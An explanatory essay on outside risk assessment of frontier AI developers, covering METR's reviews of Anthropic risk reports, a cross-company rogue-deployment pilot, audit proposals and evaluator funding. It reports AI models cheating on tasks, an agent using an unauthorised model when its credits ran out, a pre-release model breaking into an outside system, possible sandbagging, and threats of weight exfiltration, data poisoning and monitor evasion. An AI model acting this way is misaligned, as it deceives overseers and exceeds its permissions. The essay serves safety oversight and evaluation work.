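# Third-Party Risk Assessment of Whole AI Developers

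## Why assess the developer and not only the model

In a third-party risk assessment of an AI developer, an outside body judges how much danger a company that trains frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, poses to the public. The assessor considers all the company's models together, including unreleased ones, along with how staff use them, the safeguards around them and the decisions managers make about them. It repeats the assessment at intervals. The practice is new and grew out of pre-deployment evaluation, in which outsiders test one model shortly before its developer releases it.

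A handful of organisations assess AI developers or do work that supports such assessments. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, and has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department and tests models under agreements with their developers. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, works on how frontier developers should be audited. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon.

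### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

The developer gives the assessor access to a nearly finished model, usually for a few days or weeks before the planned launch. At minimum, the assessor can send the model prompts and run it as an agent that takes many steps on a computer by itself. Sometimes the developer also provides a version without the usual safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do. AISI used such a version to test the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the model, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network.

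Scores alone can mislead because a model might underperform on purpose. METR tried to address this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering, helped show that GPT-5 was probably not holding back. The review also showed that the model cheated on many tasks. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the measured results were not misleading. The checklist matters because anyone reading a chain of thought needs information that only the developer has, such as whether training rewarded the model for reasoning that merely looked innocent.

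The developer decides whether to release a model and with which protections. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the document of test results published with the model), Anthropic recorded some increase in the model's ability to conceal sabotage and in overly agentic behaviour when using a computer. It judged that neither affected the case for deployment, and released the model under a set of protections it calls AI Safety Level 3.

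### What a test before launch leaves out

In January 2025 METR argued that this arrangement is based on an analogy with ordinary products. Cars undergo crash tests and medical devices undergo clinical trials before sale because the main danger is to the buyer and begins with the sale. A powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it, as soon as it exists. METR preferred to compare such models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society demands strong security long before deployment.

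The first gap is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that developed it, often before public release. METR pointed out that during this period an employee could misuse the model, or the model itself, running as an agent with unintended goals, could sabotage research or copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to computers outside the company's control. Thieves could also steal the weights. Testing that starts after internal use has begun is too late to prevent harm already under way, and METR noted that some of these risks can arise even during training.

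In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real outside system during one of Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three other break-ins. That search missed a set of transcripts that included the January case, which staff came across in August while gathering material to share with METR. The system card for Opus 4.6 could not have mentioned the break-in, because nobody at the company had noticed it. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. None of this was a catastrophe, and it happened in testing rather than in everyday internal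 work. Still, a pre-release model caused harm outside the company, and Anthropic discovered it while preparing for an outside review.

Safeguards are a second gap in model-only assessment, because they belong to the company as much as to any model. Anthropic runs classifiers, small filtering models, that are supposed to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, attributes the failure to a setting meant only for internal use. The setting affected about 50,000 outside contractors and also switched off logging, so the company's normal monitoring had no logs of these chats to check. A later review found no evidence of misuse. An evaluator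 who tested the public product during those eleven months would presumably have reported, correctly, that the filters worked. Finding the fault required examining who else could access the models and how.

The repairs after the break-ins were also company-wide. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had paused riskier training environments for pre-release models for several weeks, extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents, and begun building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. An assessor has to look at the company to learn whether such controls exist and work. Members of Congress have also sought information that a benchmark score cannot provide. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including which of its internal systems a compromised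 model could reach.

Model evaluations are also limited by time. METR wrote that it did its April 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short period and with only simple software around the model. A launch date puts pressure on everyone, and the most informative evidence may take the longest to collect. Anthropic took more than half a year to discover the January break-in, even with full access to its own records.

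More time would not solve the problem that a model may suspect it is being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights a finding that Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, privately considered that it might be under test in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. It did so more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with high autonomy. These scenarios matter most for loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developer's intent in ways the developer cannot stop or reverse. Good behaviour in them is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. An assessor of the whole company can also ask for records of a model's everyday work there, which may be less affected by this problem.

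### The case of Model 2

All of these gaps presuppose an eventual release. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a model it had no plan to release.

The disclosure came in Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026). A risk report is a developer's own published argument about how much risk its models pose, and the conclusions of this one apply up to its coverage date of 15 July. It described two unreleased models. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which was until then the strongest model Anthropic had given to anyone outside the company. Staff used Model 2 heavily, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) lists writing software and generating training data among its tasks. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it routinely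 trains of models it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

Anthropic had two measures of how much stronger it was, and they point to rather different answers. One is an internal benchmark of 449 research and engineering problems from the company's work, with the following results.

| Model | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
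| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's estimated minimum for a full substitute for its technical staff | 85% |

吕 reported that Model 2 scored only about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the other measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, with a wide margin of error. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, estimated that this would be about a month of normal progress, but guessed that it was an underestimate because a model built for internal work may lack general polish. The research benchmark is also an imperfect measure, since Mythos 5 scored lower on it than its predecessor. So the gap in general ability may have been small, but Model 2 did stand out on the company's own research work, where a model without any outside users can do the most harm.

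If release were the only trigger for outside scrutiny, no assessor would have received Model 2, because it would have had no launch date. Outsiders would still have been testing Mythos 5, the strongest released model, while a stronger one wrote code and produced training data inside the company. If Model 2 had tampered with that data, the first outsiders who could have noticed would have been those testing a later model, and they would have had to infer the cause from that model's behaviour.

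The public learned of Model 2 because Anthropic disclosed it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report to cover an internally deployed model once the company has determined that the model could pose certain risks significantly beyond those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. But the company makes that determination itself. Earlier in the year, outsiders had learned of Mythos through a data leak, which Fortune (2026) reported in March. An assessor who can ask a developer for a list of every model its staff are using does not have to depend on the developer's determination or on a leak.

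Once Model 2 was disclosed, outsiders could assess it. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the models' contribution to AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

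That disagreement is hard to state in terms of one model. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate for reasons that plausibly include automated research. A tester can try to measure the first condition in a model, but the second depends on how many people use the models, what work they use them for, and how much computing power the company has, so the evidence for it lies in the company's operations. METR later studied the question at the company level in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

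If outsiders had examined each model before staff began to use it widely, Model 2 would have come under scrutiny without any assessment of the company, so there is a good case for earlier testing. METR recommended in January 2025 that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and Anthropic has a review process for that stage. But a developer with many exploratory models would have to decide which ones to submit for testing, and outsiders would need a way to check that choice. Earlier testing would also not have addressed the contractors' missing filters.

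### From testing models to assessing companies

In January 2025, METR asked developers for better forecasts of what their next models could do, stronger security, monitoring of internal use, whistleblower protection and more openness about models the public had not seen. It also wanted independent experts to scrutinise the measures developers took, but it did not propose regular assessments of whole companies.

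METR's GPT-5 evaluation was a step towards assessing developers, because METR also asked about near-future models and needed the developer's answers to interpret its own measurements. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) credits that work with inspiring a proposal to periodically assess the risk of loss of control at each developer, taking the company "as an entity" instead of one model at a time. METR would combine capability tests of the most advanced models, real-world impacts, extrapolation and information requested from the companies into a public judgement about the whole industry. It ran a first pilot in 2026.

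One reason to want an industry-wide view is that similar failures occur at more than one company. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) addressed an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as well as patterns in agents' behaviour across developers.

Developers were changing their own reporting at about the same time. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, which were not tied to model launches. The first covered Anthropic's AI systems together and included sections on monitoring internal coding work and securing model weights. thezvi had been sceptical of periodic reports but changed his mind after reading the August one, because the company had revealed alarming things it was not obliged to disclose. He still doubted the company's assurance that monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, because the unintended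 internet access had gone unnoticed for so long.

### Why tests before release remain useful

METR called pre-deployment evaluations probably necessary but insufficient. It said they are suited to preventing harms such as criminals using a public model for cyberattacks and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. These dangers come from the public's use of a model, and a developer can do the most about them in the weeks before launch. Anthropic, for example, released one model in two forms because of its powerful capabilities. According to the system card, Claude Fable 5 went on general release with added safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5, with relevant safeguards lifted, went to a small number of trusted partners. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities,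 according to Axios. It is unclear how far outside testers influenced either decision, but both companies could still choose how to release their models.

Timing matters even more for models whose weights anyone can download. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies from other people's computers. METR contributed to OpenAI's risk assessment of one such model, gpt-oss-120b. If an assessment of the whole company happened to take place two months after such a model's release, a bad result would come too late to keep the weights from being distributed.

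Model assessments and developer assessments also depend on each other. METR could not fully interpret its GPT-5 results without facts about OpenAI, and it cannot judge a company's exposure to loss of control without knowing what the company's models can do. Assessing the developer may be becoming more important. Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that its most concrete task-based tests no longer detect increases in its models' capabilities. When tests can no longer show that a model is too weak to do serious damage, the argument for safety has to rest more on whether the company would notice the model trying to do damage and could stop it.

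## Choosing what the assessment must establish

"How dangerous is this developer?" is too broad to answer directly, so an assessor examining a whole company has to choose a narrower question. Assessors have done this by reviewing a developer's argument about its own risk, forming their own judgement about several developers at once, or auditing a developer against specific claims or standards.

A favourable result means something different in each case. A reviewer may agree that risk is low and still think the developer argued the point badly. A developer may pass an audit of every claim it has made even if nobody has looked at the dangers it made no claims about.

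### Reviewing the developer's own risk report

Here the developer does most of the writing. It writes a report explaining why it thinks its models pose little risk, usually gives the assessor a fuller version than the public will see, and answers questions about it. The assessor then judges whether the evidence and reasoning support the conclusion. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports in this way since 2025.

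The first review, published in October 2025, examined the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic defined sabotage as actions that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could start, including a model poisoning the training data of its successors, hiding backdoors in code, and copying itself out of the company. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low, mainly because Opus 4 made too many mistakes on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions.

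According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the process took about two months. On 20 August, Anthropic shared a full draft, a draft review by one of its own teams, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 fell below one of its autonomy thresholds. METR had Anthropic complete an assurance checklist, as OpenAI had done for GPT-5, and asked for more detail on five points. It then rated Anthropic's main claims on how complete the evidence was, how good the reasoning was, and whether METR agreed. It found no "critical" problems, which it defined as those likely to change the main conclusion.

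One of the five points shows what a review can achieve. Anthropic first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out of its reasoning and still act on them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An outsider with access only to the finished model probably could not have prompted that correction.

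An earlier version of METR's review contained 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version contained 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new. METR's main remaining disagreement was that Opus 4 could be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never showed up in its chain of thought. The model might also recognise a test without reasoning about it in writing. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it thought the evidence in the report was strong enough overall and Opus 4's limited abilities made the remaining doubts less worrying.

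Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, relied less on the model's incompetence. Anthropic argued that its usual training was unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals, that alignment tests had found no sign of any, and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests. It also argued that the model's limited ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans would make ambitious harm very difficult under the company's safeguards.

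METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), finished in March, accepts the conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but makes two major objections. One concerns the alignment tests, many of which used artificial scenarios that the model could probably recognise. Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. The tests had also missed some misbehaviour. While METR was measuring Opus 4.6's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time), it found 19 runs in which the model cheated. It had found five for Opus 4.5, but with different infrastructure and different checks for cheating, so the comparison is rough. METR marked itself "uncertain" on the claim that the model could not hide bad goals from the tests.

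The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR did not trust to catch worrying new abilities. METR wanted falsifiable predictions about long tasks.

This review also led Anthropic to change its report. METR received a draft on 11 February, asked about more than two dozen points, and sent Anthropic its criticisms on 25 February. After Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. One significant objection was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, as the main source of misalignment, although earlier training stages could plausibly cause it too.

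Private answers did not always reassure METR. Anthropic told METR that one experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably made Opus 4.6 look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more worried that the other experiments had undetected problems.

METR also said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This was reasonable evidence at the time, but it was weaker than it looked, because the value of a record without known incidents depends on how well people have searched for them. An early version of the same model had broken into an outside system in January, and nobody at Anthropic noticed until August.

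METR was harsher in May 2026, when it reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued there that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Much of the case rested on another staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the level of risk. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research well before fully automating it. Such a speedup could contribute to the same danger.

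METR accepted the conclusion because its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields since its release. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence.

METR published two versions of this review as well and recommended that readers use the first, which assessed the report as originally received. This is sensible because when a developer fixes gaps that a reviewer pointed out, a reviewer assessing the final text is partly grading their own suggestions. The first version gives a better idea of how well the developer reasons without help.

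On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. By then Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic's argument had grown to eight main claims. The company now separated known misalignment from misalignment it might have missed, and bad goals that a model has in every context from those that appear only in some.

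Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the wider access that Anthropic had since announced for outside evaluators. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to alignment training and safeguards, and described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

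METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk in all four of these reviews, and again in November, when it reviewed the August report's section on automated research. Those verdicts don't show that METR's opinion of the supporting argument had become much worse by October. In 2025 it thought the report's evidence was sufficient, but a year later it was relying mostly on what the models could not yet do. That reassurance lasts only until a more capable model arrives. The evidence from public use that helped in March and May would not exist for an unreleased model like Model 2.

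A review still takes an assessor relatively little work, because the company gathers most of the evidence itself. It also commits the company to an argument that outsiders can challenge. The main weakness is that the developer chooses what to argue about. An assessor can point out an omission but may be unable to fill it. In March, for example, METR said that Anthropic's case depended partly on the assumption that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale with weaker safeguards, and that Anthropic should have listed this assumption. An assessor cannot verify it from Anthropic's documents, because it concerns what happens inside other companies.

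### Forming an independent judgement across companies

METR instead chose the question itself when it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in February and March 2026. It asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

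The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and their chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about how the models worked, how staff used them, what monitoring was in place and which incidents had occurred. METR reported privately before publishing its Frontier Risk Report in May. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra led the work, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video and transcript from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that covers AI risk and careers.

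The analysis considers the agents' means, motive and opportunity. Means are what the agents can do, motive is whether they would try something harmful, and opportunity is whether the attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards. A rogue deployment requires all three, so an assessor who can confidently rule out one has ruled out the threat.

METR studied means using six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. It also asked the companies what their agents did day to day. Agents finished projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in rebuilding an existing program or looking for security holes. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Claude Opus 4.7,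 which was given four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible, and made none in four attempts.

The evidence for motive came largely from cheating. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish them or appear to have finished them. Once METR made one programming task hard enough, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts.

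According to 80,000 Hours, an agent that cheats on tests might also start a rogue deployment to get more computing power, which agents often run short of. In one case, Opus 4.6 was told to solve a problem using GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, but the account for it had no credit left. Opus 4.6 reasoned that the scoring only checked its output, so it searched the web for someone offering a free model and used that instead. An agent with this habit and access to a company's data centres might take more computing power without permission just to complete a task.

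METR said it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment or to benchmarks meant to measure a model's inclination to misbehave, and relied more on incidents from real work and from its own difficult tasks.

As for opportunity, agents commonly inherit the permissions of the employee they work for, including the ability to start computing jobs in the cloud. METR also tested monitoring systems, including Anthropic's from inside the company, and found that they caught many instances of bad behaviour but that a skilled attacker could get around them. However, 80,000 Hours reported that Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to model weights, so an agent trying to steal them would need someone else's approval.

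METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. 80,000 Hours wrote that models "now have" the means, motive and opportunity, which is stronger than METR's wording.

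The reassuring half of this conclusion depended on non-public information. METR established from details of the models' architecture that each company's most capable model could not do long step-by-step reasoning without writing it in its chain of thought. Reading the chain of thought was therefore likely to reveal a hard task such as running a secret operation. METR said the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it state a limit on the risk without caveats that its earlier projects had needed.

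Some of the evidence still depended on the companies' word. They told METR that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, but Anthropic had needed to correct itself on a closely related subject in 2025. The companies could report only the incidents they had noticed. METR tested monitoring from the inside at only one of the four companies.

Participation was also voluntary. xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, for instance, were not in the pilot, and companies that agree to such scrutiny may well be more careful than those that do not, so the result is not a finding about the whole industry. The pilot also did not cover terrorists misusing a model or spies stealing one.

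The approach works best when a danger could arise at several companies and none of them has written a good account of it. The assessor can ask every company the same question, including a developer that has published no risk report. But readers have to trust the assessor a great deal, because "plausibly" summarises many separate judgements about benchmarks, incidents and safeguards that another competent team might have weighed differently. The conclusion also goes out of date quickly. This one described models from February and March, and by mid-July Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 heavily.

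### Auditing against claims and standards

An audit starts from a specific statement the company has made or a rule it ought to follow. The auditor gathers enough evidence to say whether the company's practice matches it.

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, and his co-authors proposed a design for frontier AI auditing. By their definition, outsiders rigorously verify what a developer claims about safety and security, and also evaluate whether its systems and conduct meet the standards that apply to them. Auditors would need deep and secure access to non-public information. Audits would cover the whole company, including internal deployment, information security and how managers make safety decisions, as well as the products the public can use.

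The definition combines two different jobs. Verifying a claim means finding out whether the developer has told the truth. Evaluating it against a standard means finding out whether the developer's conduct is good enough, which requires someone to have decided what good enough is. A company that admits it has no monitoring could do well on honesty and badly on conduct.

Brundage and his co-authors also described four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems with limited time and access, as the better outside evaluations already do. At level 2, they see more non-public information and look more closely at how the company works. At level 3, they rely still less on what the developer tells them. Level 4 requires continuous verification that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditors, which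 Brundage and his co-authors consider strong enough to support an international treaty.

They recommended level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The highest levels need more technical work before auditors can apply them. Treating level 4 as a distant goal seems right, because an auditor would have to detect a secret training run or falsified logs at a company whose engineers know its systems far better than any outsider could.

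Audits are most useful for checking claims that are clearly true or false and that the developer might be wrong about without knowing. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons, which did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, are a good example. An auditor checking a claim that the filters covered all users would have asked for a list of every route to the models, including those for contractors and staff, and tested whether the filters were on for each. This check requires no theory of how AI might escape human control. Whether a developer requires two people to approve access to model weights also has a clear answer. 80,000 Hours knew that Google DeepMind planned to introduce this requirement but could not say whether it had done so by May 2026, which an auditor with access could find out.

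But a company that makes few claims gives the auditor little to check, and one that makes vague claims may be almost impossible to fail. The claim that "the risk of catastrophe is very low" is extremely important, but auditors have no agreed procedure for confirming it. If METR's reviews had only had to pass or fail Anthropic's conclusions about the level of risk, METR would have passed them every time, even in May 2026, when it found the supporting evidence inadequate.

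### The dispute over auditing now

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some safety and security details confidential, and a layperson could not interpret many of those details anyway. Supporters of auditing therefore argue that someone independent has to examine the evidence on the public's behalf. They also point to other industries, where leaving companies to check themselves has worked poorly. They think audits should start soon, without waiting for a mature science of AI risk, because developers are already making decisions about powerful models.

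Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks this gets the order wrong. She wrote in September, after a series of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved. Many people in the industry had begun to call for slower development, and there was much discussion of outside groups verifying promises to slow down. Cotra considers verification and auditing valuable roles for third parties, but she argues, speaking for herself and not for METR, that there is not yet much anyone could verify about loss of control.

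She gives several reasons. Companies do not make structured, standard claims about this risk that evidence could clearly confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an increasingly powerful model would try to undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training improved a model's behavior or only its benchmark scores. Even forecasts a few months ahead are uncertain, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve their successors will suddenly produce something far more dangerous.

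Cotra wants standards to eventually be enforced across the industry and internationally. But people cannot agree on what developers should do until they have a shared picture of how large the risk is now, what each company is doing about it, and how well those measures work. She therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish much more concrete evidence. An investigator would act more like a scientist than like an auditor with a list of claims, forming hypotheses about the risk and looking for creative ways to test them.

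Publication is central to her proposal. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to exchange detailed safety information in private, so they learn from each other's public documents, which rarely contain enough detail to copy. Publication could also let scientists outside the companies contribute. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from rapid progress, so they might favour a more cautious balance between speed and safety. If assessors publish their evidence and methods, others can also judge the assessors, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly assessor.

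Assurance levels are an attempt to solve the same problem. They show the public how thoroughly an auditor looked, but not whether the audited test was a good one. A level 4 audit could establish with great confidence that a company ran an alignment test, even if the test was a poor measure of alignment. This seems to me a serious objection to relying on audits to determine whether a model has dangerous goals, but a much weaker one when the question is whether filters are running or who can access the weights.

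Cotra's plan also has a difficulty, because the best evidence may be the hardest to publish. She accepts that limited staff time and the need to protect intellectual property will make full openness impossible. When METR investigated the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code. Cotra still thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. In the November assessment of AI research at Anthropic, however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In such a case, readers have to rely on an expert who has seen the confidential material, much as supporters of auditing say.

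The disagreement is therefore mostly about which claims are ready for an audit. It is reasonable to want auditors to check practical safeguards this year, and also to think that no auditor would know what to look for when checking a future model for hidden goals. Priorities still conflict, because few people have the skills and access to check either whether a company follows its own policy or whether the policy would help, and an assessor who spends a month on the first question has less time for the second.

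### Which form suits which purpose

The person commissioning an assessment can start from the decision it has to inform.

| What someone needs to know | Suitable form | What to ask of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to rely on a developer's published risk report | Review of the report | Separate verdicts on the conclusion and on the argument, based on the report as first received |
| Whether a particular danger exists at several developers | The assessor's own judgement | The same question for every company, and a clear account of who did not take part |
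| Whether a safeguard is working or a developer is keeping a promise | Audit | A claim specific enough to turn out false, and a search for exceptions |
| Whether training has given a model safe goals | Open-ended investigation, since nobody can yet certify this | Enough published evidence for other scientists to reach a different conclusion |

A regulator deciding whether a company may continue a risky project will probably need more than one of these. An audit could confirm that the promised safeguards exist, but the regulator would also need someone to judge whether they are strong enough for the models in question. A company's board has to decide whether to believe its own staff, so it might begin with a review. A government worried about loss of control across the industry would be much better served by a study like METR's pilot than by a review of one developer's report.

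The results of one assessment can also supply the question for another. METR's finding that the leading models needed to write out long chains of reasoning was a scientific result about four companies in early 2026. A developer could turn it into a specific claim in its risk report, and a reviewer could consider how much of the safety argument depends on it. An auditor could recheck the claim whenever the developer changed its architecture. If a new model could do the same reasoning without writing it down, the developer would need a different argument for trusting its monitors, and the assessor would know which part of the old conclusion to withdraw.

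## Securing independence and participation

An assessor cannot learn much about a company without its cooperation, but cooperating also gives the company ways to influence the result. The two sides can limit this influence most easily before work starts, while neither knows what the assessor will find. They need to agree on who pays, which personal and business ties are unacceptable, whether the company can withdraw, and whether the public will find out if it does.

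### Who pays the assessor

METR relies on donations from foundations, individuals, pooled charitable funds and AISI, plus a small contract to advise the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by frontier company employees or at their direction. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, described an earlier, looser policy under which METR would take money from individual lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts stayed below half of its funding. She listed this among METR's conflicting incentives. The stricter rule is an improvement, because lab employees often own shares that could lose value after an unfavorable assessment.

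METR accepts large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which developers meter and sell the use of their models. Gyges (2026) argues in a hostile essay, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that an assessor who takes tokens worth millions of dollars is not financially independent. How METR uses the tokens matters, because nobody should have to pay a company to test its models. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, which donors would otherwise have to fund, and a developer could stop providing them at any time. If METR published the value of the tokens it gets from each company, readers could judge how much it would lose if that company withdrew them.

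AVERI is also funded by donations but sets different limits on them. According to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*, its donors include the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, the AI Underwriting Company, which works on AI insurance, and several current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. No donor provides a majority of the money. Five developers have offered AVERI credits for using their models. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reported in January that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, told Kahn that the lab employees among his donors "know where the bodies are buried" and would love to see more accountability. That may be true, but some of them may also own shares in the companies AVERI wants audited.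 This matters less than it would at METR, because AVERI mainly designs audits and plans to carry out only pilots itself.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. In September 2026 it named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator, meaning that Accenture's staff will work inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's. Under the arrangement described in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, is in charge of testing models and safeguards and assessing alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had called for pooled or government funding instead in its own announcement. Anthropic explained that it was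 paying directly because neither exists yet.

Accenture's business ties to Anthropic may threaten its independence as an evaluator more than the fee does. Its annual revenue is around $70 billion, so it would not depend on even $200 million a year from one client. But Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and eWeek's *Accenture and Anthropic Launch Massive AI Partnership* (2025) describes a multi-year alliance between the two, with a dedicated Accenture Anthropic Business Group. If Accenture's evaluators concluded that Claude was unsafe to use widely, they would be damaging a business their own colleagues are trying to build.

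On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than a hundred researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations published an open letter on how to embed evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that frontier companies neither own nor govern the evaluating organisation, do no other significant business with it, and offer it no reward that depends on its findings. Accenture clearly seems to fail the condition about other business. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a looser test, that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm of Accenture's size could pass that test.

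| Assessor | Main source of money | What developers provide | Tie most likely to worry a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Free tokens | Staff with friends, spouses or former colleagues at developers |
| AVERI | Donations, some from lab employees | Offers of free credits | Donors who may own shares in developers |
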